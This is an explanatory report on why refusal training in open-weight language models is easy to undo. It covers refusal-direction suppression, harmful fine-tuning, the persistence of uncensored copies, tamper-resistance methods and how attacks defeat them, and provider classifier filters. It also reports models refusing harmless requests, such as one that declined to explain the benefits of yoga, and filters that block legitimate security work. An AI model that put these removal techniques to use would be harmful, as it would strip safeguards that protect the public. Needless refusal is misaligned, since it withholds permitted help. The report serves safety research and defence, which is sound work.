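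Shared risks like this make a model easier to remove than the formula implies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Hugging Face bans a model and deletes all ten copies, and that moderators otherwise have a 50% chance of catching each copy separately. Each copy then has a 65% chance of removal overall. If the removals were independent, at least one copy would survive 98.7% of the time. Because a ban deletes every copy at once, the figure is only 69.9%.

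If Hugging Face banned uncensored models, copies would remain available on other platforms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,826 of the uncensored models it studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Even on a single platform, moderators may struggle to find every copy. A search for exact duplicates would miss compressed versions, because compression changes the file, and uploaders can give copies harmless names.

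The formula also assumes that the number of copies is fixed, but people can upload more. Anyone who has a model on a hard drive can put it back online, and no platform can delete that private copy. If one copy has no chance of removal, the probability of removing them all is zero. The developer of the automated tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if platforms take down the models people make with it. As long as the tool and the original model remain available, someone can make a new unrestricted version without a copy of the old one.

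Takedowns can still make a model harder to find, which matters if most programmers choose whatever is easiest to install. But takedowns achieve little when a close substitute stays online. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In November, the same uploader was still offering another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed to anyone who accepted the conditions on its page.

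## Why is trained refusal so easy to undo?

Removing a model's refusals can take only minutes because refusal training changes the model so little. It makes refusals more likely for some requests but doesn't have to erase the knowledge needed to answer them.

### What refusal training rewards

In the simplest method, people write refusals to a collection of harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the model's weights until it finds those refusals likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the standard objective for training on examples. For one example it is:

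L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the harmful request, y is the example refusal, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and θ stands for all the model's weights. P is the probability the model assigns to token yₜ after the request and the refusal's earlier tokens. Σₜ adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token. L is the loss, averaged over all the examples, which training reduces. It would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows when any token is unlikely.

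Nothing in the formula is specific to safety. With harmful answers in place of the refusals, the same objective trains a model to comply.

Another method gives the model two answers to the same request, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. A widely used version is direct preference optimisation. It does without the separate model of people's ratings that older methods needed, as Young (2025) explains in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for one kind of refusal removal.) The loss for one pair of answers is:

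L(θ) = −log σ( β × [ log( P(r | x; θ) / P₀(r | x) ) − log( P(h | x; θ) / P₀(h | x) ) ] )

The preferred answer r is a refusal, and the rejected answer h is harmful. P is the probability of the whole answer under the current weights, and P₀ is its probability under the weights before this stage of training. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the harmful answer becomes less likely.

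### A toy example

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a particular harmful request only by refusing or agreeing. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer opens with a refusal | 5% | 99% |
| The answer opens by agreeing | 95% | 1% |
| Harmful content follows a refusal opening | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful content follows an agreeing opening | 80% | 80% |
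| Harmful content overall | 76.1% | 2.8% |

Refusal training cut the chance of harmful content from 76.1% to 2.8% by changing only how the model's responses begin. If something makes a response begin with agreement, the chance rises to 80%, because the model can still generate the rest.

Both objectives reward this shortcut. Suppose that before refusal training, once a refusal has begun, the model gives the rest of the example refusal a probability of 50%. The loss on that example is then 3.69, of which the unlikely opening contributes 3.00. Raising the probability of a refusal opening to 99% cuts the loss to 0.70, of which the opening contributes 0.01. The preference loss, with β set to 0.5, falls from 0.69 to 0.02. It compares the probabilities of whole answers, so an unlikely opening is enough to make the harmful answer unlikely, even if the model could still complete it well.

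### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Each model began more than 96% of its answers with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

The researchers then tested versions of the two models from before refusal training by starting their answers with the first few words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These versions had learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues. Conversely, once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models' chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

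Trained refusal is easy to undo partly because people rarely write training examples in which somebody starts to give harmful help and then refuses. When people rate the model's own answers instead, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for them to mark down. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the remaining words are easy to predict, so the training has little left to correct. The toy example also illustrates this.

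A small amount of further training can therefore undo much of a model's refusal training. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most in the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on harmless material can weaken refusals, so a developer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose may weaken them by accident.

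These experiments used small models that are now more than two years old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still says that the safety training of current models works almost exclusively on the first few tokens, but it cites the 2024 results as evidence.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that a harmful turn in the middle of an answer can have the same effect as one at the beginning. Newer models that reason at length before answering have more places where this could happen. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning problems, models can reason their way out of a refusal without any help from the user.

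### A small part of the model's activity

A model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a particular combination of changes to those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction on which refusal depended.

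The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed that direction, and began refusing harmless ones when they strengthened it. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Permanently suppressing the direction in a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing.

Some refusals survived when a system prompt supported them. A modified Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% of 159 harmful requests with Meta's standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Alibaba's Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). Because a seller can leave out the prompt, the figures without it better indicate what he could offer.

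Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of the direction. They acknowledge that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as "harm" or "danger".

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer questions that are too vague, and to play along with users who assume the model has a body. Each kind had its own direction, and some of these directions had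 almost nothing in common.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the one for safety, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Suppressing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal reduced every kind.

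The "single direction" account of how models refuse was therefore too simple, but disturbing one direction may still be enough to stop them from refusing.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just before the answer begins. To tell them apart, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's reply about a harmless request from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at no.

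The same researchers found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of which requests were harmful. This suggests that refusal training mostly connects that judgement to a refusal, and that further training can break the connection without removing the judgement. The surviving judgement can also be used to detect jailbreaks. In one test on a Qwen model, a detector that read it recognised 75% of jailbreaks based on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a filter that Meta had trained for the purpose.

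In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that the researchers counted only the word "No" as a refusal in the added-question test, although "No" answers the question instead of declining it. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words directly. They left open whether models have any general concept of declining to answer.

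*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate, and proposes further training to link them. However, the training is meant to counter jailbreaks rather than changes to the model's weights.

### Competing aims and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (2023) offers two other explanations for the failures of refusal training. One is that developers train a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a request can make these aims conflict. The other is that the main training run covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that the refusal examples didn't cover.

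The first explanation fits a result from *Guardrails Under Test*, in which models complied far more often when the user claimed to be doing research than when the user stated an intent to harm. Each question was asked only once, with no follow-up or jailbreak, so a persistent user would probably get more compliance. Some requests are more acceptable when made for research, so part of the increase may be reasonable judgement, even though the models couldn't check the claim.

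Languages test the second explanation well, because refusal examples are scarce in many of them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the extra failures in these languages to how the model acts on a harmful request, not to a failure to represent it as harmful. This matches the separation between harmfulness and refusal, and it narrows the coverage explanation, because the model's recognition of harm carries over to the new language better than its refusals do. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case using combined jailbreaks, which can succeed even when the model resists each one alone.

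Both explanations matter most for wrappers, which rely on jailbreaks. They explain less about downloaded models, because someone who changes the weights doesn't need to exploit the model's helpfulness or find an unfamiliar wording. For those models, the better explanation is that refusal is concentrated in a few words and a small part of the internal activity. Helpfulness training is presumably why a model gives a full and orderly answer once its refusals are removed.

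### Refusal rates before and after

Developers have had more than two years to respond to these findings. Young (2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*) tested whether newer models resist refusal removal better, using five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. An automatic judge scored the answers to 972 harmful requests. The last column gives a range because Young applied several removal methods to each model, four for most and five for the two smallest.

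| Model | Refusal rate, unmodified | Refusal rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 26.6–73.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 0.6–90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 10.8–68.3% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 4.7–52.6% |
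| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 18.0–73.8% |

How much refusal a model kept depended heavily on the method used to remove it. Gemma 4 31B kept all its refusals under one method and lost nearly all of them under another. The OLMo models showed the clearest sign of growing resistance. After methods that suppress directions, the newer release's refusal rate was on average 37 percentage points higher than the older one's. This may be because more varied refusal openings spread refusal across more of the model's activity, an explanation with some support from a study of a much smaller OLMo model. But after a method that doesn't rely on directions, the newer release refused slightly less often than the older one.

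Even the lowest refusal rates in the table overstate how much refusal survives. Young also tested eight modified models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than the best version in the study. The public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for the study's best version, and the public version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. A seller can use a successful model that somebody has already uploaded, without having a reliable method for removing refusals.

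Small differences in refusal rate between modified models mean little. When Young repeated the removal on the two smallest models, the refusal rate typically changed by 9.4 percentage points, and once by 25.2. The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Counting stock refusal phrases gave about the same average as the automatic judge, but the two methods differed by 7.0 points on average for individual modified models. A gap of that size would put a seller's advertised refusal rate of 7.5% at 0.5% or 14.5% under the other method, and such advertised figures are unverified until someone else measures them.

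Young's 2025 comparison shows that phrase counting can overcount refusals. After refusal was removed, eight models of 7 to 12 billion weights still gave between 2 and 54 apparent refusals per 100 harmful requests. On 900 answers from a different test, phrase counting classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way. Most of the disagreements came from answers that warned the user and then complied.

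A model that doesn't refuse won't always give a harmful answer. In the 2026 study, a second classifier judged 75.1% of the non-refusals from the larger modified models to be harmful. The rest may have been evasive, incomplete or wrong.

### What the models lose

Refusal removal usually costs a model little of its ability. In the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six newer models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with these results:

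| Model | Unmodified | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | 72.6% |

Young's 2026 study used five tests, including tests of coding and following instructions. The average change for its 42 main modified models ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The four small gains are probably due to chance.

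Some attempts to remove refusals seriously damage the model. In the 2025 comparison, one tool cut the mathematics score of Yi 1.5 9B, a Chinese model, from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another raised it to 72.4%. This suggests that the loss came from the way the first tool changed the weights, rather than from the removal of refusals itself. In the 2026 study, a more aggressive version of one method halved the refusals remaining in Gemma 4 31B but lowered the model's average score by 21.4 points.

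Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell more consistently. Arditi and colleagues report losses of 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each of five families. They point out that the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Wollschläger and colleagues found a more precise direction that reduced the loss by 40% on average, so crude removal explains only part of the loss. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1% unmodified, 52.8% with the older approach and 56.7% with the newer one.

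In the 2026 study, 41 of the 42 modified models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, which benefits customers with ordinary purposes. But removing refusal doesn't give a model skills it lacked. Young cites an experiment in which a model's compliance with unsafe requests went up from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 46% to 50%.

### Honesty and other trained values

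Developers also train models to be honest, admit uncertainty and treat people fairly, and a refusal rate measures none of these traits. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models and saw no change in the models' chat personality or other behaviour. So a model can lose its refusals and keep other traits. The experiments don't show whether those traits are harder to remove, because the researchers didn't try to remove them.

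Other evidence suggests that changing one behavior in a model can change others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to write insecure code later gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Training on harmful examples may have wider effects than suppressing a direction, so this result may not hold for every unrestricted model. Young also cites a study in which removing refusal made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task it had never refused.

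The lower TruthfulQA scores don't show whether honesty is as fragile as refusal, because the test measures whether answers are accurate on sensitive subjects, not whether a model would deceive its user. To find out, researchers would have to work as hard at removing honesty as they have at removing refusal.

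## Can an open-weight model be built so that its safeguards last?

A company that publishes a model's weights can't update the copies people have already downloaded, so any safeguard in them has to last without the company's help. Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo because the model keeps the knowledge it needs to give a harmful answer. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, to remove it later, or to make the weights hard to change without ruining the model. Some developers also delay releasing the weights.

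None of these methods can protect a model forever. Someone with enough data and computing power could teach it whatever the developer left out.

### Resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. It can be measured by the data, computing and skill needed to restore a harmful ability while keeping the model useful. A model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to a criminal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Without that condition, one attack made Qwen3 8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

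Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model currently costs little. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights. Only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can download the result. If a safeguard cost $50,000 to defeat and 1,000 people used the modified model, the cost would be $50 per user. A lasting safeguard therefore has to deter even the most determined person who is willing to share the modified model.

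Developers can easily overestimate how hard a safeguard is to remove if they test only the attacks they had in mind when designing it. Suppose a model's harmfulness after an attack is scored from 0 to 1, and nine attacks leave it at 0.05 while a tenth raises it to 0.90. The average is only 0.135, but an attacker who tries all ten reaches 0.90. The test has to include someone who knows how the safeguard works and changes approach when an attack fails.

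Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found safeguards last much longer in their inventors' tests than in tests by other researchers. Inventors often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, each of which is one update to the weights. In other researchers' tests, the best safeguards survived only several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous material out

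A developer can filter the text for the main training run so that the model never learns certain facts. In the leading experiment (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For safety, they filtered out biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

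A program first searched every document for terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, including many harmless documents. For the final stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored many of them, so it removed about 5% of that stage's data instead of about 9%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

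The researchers then tested the models with questions about the missing biology. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

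Next, the researchers tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by training them on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards that developers add after the main training run.

That much retraining is still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost $102 to $136 at a guessed rental price of $3 to $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

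O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. The 24,453 documents they used for retraining came from a project that cost its creators more than $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Here too, only the first attacker would bear the cost if they published the data. People already share malicious training datasets online, though 10a Labs did not say that any it found covered biological weapons.

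The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much retraining the filtered models could withstand. The models were also small and weak by current standards. A much larger model might work out some missing facts from related ones it had learned.

### When the user supplies the facts

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well.

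Filtering training data removes facts but leaves the model's ability to read and use a text, which it needs for almost any task. A user can therefore supply the missing facts by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers argue that the model probably adds little then, because the user could have searched for the same information directly.

Their test only partly supports this argument. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so a good score shows that a model can look up an answer. It doesn't show whether the model could explain a paper its user wouldn't understand, which would help the user more.

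### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before the main training run. A developer with a finished model may prefer unlearning, which means training the model further to suppress particular knowledge.

Circuit breaking, a well-regarded method, trains a model on two collections of text. On harmless text, the training keeps the model's internal activity as it was. On dangerous text, it pushes the activity in an unrelated direction, so that the model can't use what it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues applied this method to their unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight model. Before any tampering, it suppressed dangerous biological knowledge about as well as filtering did. It also made the model fail questions whose answers were in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

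Retraining the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the biology removed from their training data. This suggests that circuit breaking had blocked access to the facts without erasing them. An attacker could therefore undo the safeguard with free data, and a company could undo it by accident, just as it can with trained refusals.

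Other methods have done no better. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than separately against several kinds of attack. But no combination worked when the researchers retrained the model and then gave it the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, using documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain errors. The models often scored higher on the test afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

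### Training a model to withstand changes

Another approach is to attack the model during training and adjust it until it can survive. A method called TAR repeatedly simulates harmful retraining and then changes the original weights so that the attacked copy would still refuse. In simplified form, it reduces this loss:

L(θ) = average of H(a(θ)) over the attacks a in A + λ × R(θ)

As before, θ stands for the model's weights. A is the developer's collection of simulated attacks, and a(θ) is the weights after one of them. H measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. R measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and the developer chooses λ to set how much that loss matters. The method's weakness is that it covers only the attacks in A, and a real attacker can choose one outside that collection.

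Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful retraining ruin the model. Retraining follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights alters the loss fastest. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and harmless answers point in opposite directions, so that each small step towards better harmful answers makes the harmless ones worse. This defence doesn't work against someone who changes the weights without following a gradient.

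In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both methods on models with one to eight billion weights. Simple attacks that needed no retraining raised the share of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. The upper figures overstate the attacks' success, because they count a request as answered if any of dozens of modified versions of the model answered it. TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of requests, the eight-billion-weight models gave harmful answers to 26% when protected with TAR and 73% when protected with SEAM. When Kuo and colleagues added one of the attacks to the training, success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

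TamperBench, the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI's test of 21 open-weight models, is the broadest comparison so far. Hossain and colleagues modified each model in nine ways, trying up to 40 combinations of settings for each method. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of its general ability. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but in a smaller trial a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

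Five of the 21 models had safeguards meant to resist tampering. One of these safeguards, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model. But even before any attack, TAR had cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove, using three models with eight billion weights each. No method withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, but attackers could still get harmful answers.

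Some of the methods' inventors had designed them for weaker attacks, so the researchers tuned two of them against a mild attack in which only 2% of the retraining data was harmful. They then tried the full-strength attack on the same models:

| Method and model | Mild attack, unprotected | Mild attack, protected | Full attack, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
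| Booster on Llama 3 8B, before chat training | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| A version of TAR on Llama 3 8B, chat version | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

A developer who ran only the mild attack on Qwen3 8B would think the problem was almost solved. The protection may still be useful against accidents, such as a company's retraining data containing a small amount of harmful material, but it does little against a seller, who can use as much harmful data as he likes.

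TamperBench tested whether models keep refusing and did not study models that lack the knowledge to answer. Its results therefore don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*, which used weaker models without any refusal training.

### Why pathogens are easier to leave out than programming

Detailed knowledge of a dangerous pathogen depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents and still have a good general assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for biology but has worked less well against broad tendencies, such as using offensive language or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can be insulting without knowing any rare facts. In other experiments they discuss, models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text, perhaps because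 a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

Filtering out hacking skills poses a different problem, because they overlap heavily with the skills for finding and fixing flaws in software. Models learn both from a vast amount of ordinary code and technical writing. Bengio and colleagues point out that coding ability is commercially valuable but can also be misused. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably make the model a poor programmer, and few companies would want to sell it.

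A model can also learn such skills through practice. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had the model practise programming and finding security flaws in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for success. Its ability to exploit flaws grew more than the company had intended. Filtering the text in the main training run could not have prevented the model from learning through practice. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but ordinary programming practice might have taught some of the same skills.

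Much of what the trade sells also depends on general skills. Writing a phishing email takes the same skills as writing a persuasive business letter, and erotic role-play needs no secret information. Filtering training data could make unrestricted models less dangerous in a few subjects while leaving them just as useful to most of their customers.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and began offering it through its own services, but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. 杨's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai's stated aim was to limit the model's ability to attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence.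 A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights before.

According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is part of the weights. Two weeks is also far too short to filter the data and repeat the main training run of such a large model, so the company could add only the kinds of protection that have proved easiest to undo.

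Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and hosted Claude models have filters that a downloaded model lacks. Even so, the result fits other findings on open-weight models, and by September Abliteration.ai was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals.

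KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. To find out, someone would have to attack the versions from before and after it with the same effort and compare what each attack required. Z.ai also announced the schedule before it had finished the evaluation, so it is unclear whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

Delaying a model's public release can give defenders a head start. Suppose Z.ai's partners use the model to find a software flaw on the first day of the delay, and it takes 30 days to write and install a fix. With a two-week delay, attackers who download the model on release still have 16 days to exploit the flaw. If the fix takes 10 days, the flaw is closed before they get the model. A longer delay protects more software, as long as defenders keep finding flaws and people install the fixes.

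Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a much longer head start. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and that it was announced five months before their analysis of GLM-5.3. Anthropic could keep restricting access to its own model, but this head start ended when Z.ai released one with similar abilities.

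Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights. Its licence requires a safety review only from companies that host the model for others and have annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, so small sellers of unrestricted models are exempt. The model's size is a more practical obstacle, at least for hobbyists. KIberblick reports that even the most compressed version is 217 gigabytes, and that a better one, at 467 gigabytes, barely fits on a desktop computer costing more than €10,000. A commercial host can spread that expense over many customers. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model had been downloaded 94,403 times by September 2, five days after its release.

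## How well do providers' filters hold on hosted models?

A company that hosts its own model can keep improving the safeguards around it after release, which Z.ai could not do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Safety filters are the most important of these safeguards. They have made the best-protected hosted models much harder to jailbreak, but they also block many harmless requests. Some providers' models are still easy to jailbreak.

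### How a filter differs from a refusal

A model's refusal comes from the same network that could write the harmful answer. A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that only scores how harmful a request or an answer looks. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's software blocks the exchange, even if the main model does not refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer after every token, so the software can stop it partway through. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and used a language model to generate example requests and answers from it. They then translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreaks to them, and trained the classifiers on the results.

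The provider can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and training a new classifier. The main model's weights stay the same, so its other abilities don't change. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the Amazon report of June 2026.

Newer filters also use the main model's internal activity. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, add a probe, which calculates the probability *p* that an exchange is harmful:

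p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at a given token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, as before. The model already calculates *a*, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. But the probe works only for the model it was made for, so the provider needs a new one for each new model.

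The probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the two stages together flagged 0.05%. The system used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of filters. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters have the same two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

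### What Fable 5's filters block

Attackers and defenders often need the same help, so a filter for hacking can't simply block the whole subject. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block for now |
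| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying how existing malware works | Allow |

The high-risk category includes the daily work of many security professionals. A tester a bank hires to break into its network may send the same request as a criminal, and the filter can't verify that the bank authorized the test. Anthropic plans to block such requests until it can better limit them to legitimate users, though it offers Mythos 5 to vetted customers.

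For extra protection, Anthropic blocks requests that don't look clearly safe. This catches some harmless and low-risk requests, which the company calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CyberScoop reported that at launch the company described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

The fallback to Opus 4.8 is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but programmers who use the API get a refusal and a reason unless they have turned the fallback on. Anthropic said the fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests the filters were right to block, so it gives an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. The rate per request could also be much lower. If each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance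 of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions would include at least one flagged request.

The AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the wide margin by arguing that the realistic alternative to a filtered Fable 5 was using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for someone who occasionally triggers the filters, but a weaker one for a security professional whose work triggers them constantly, because Fable 5 costs more than the model that would actually answer.

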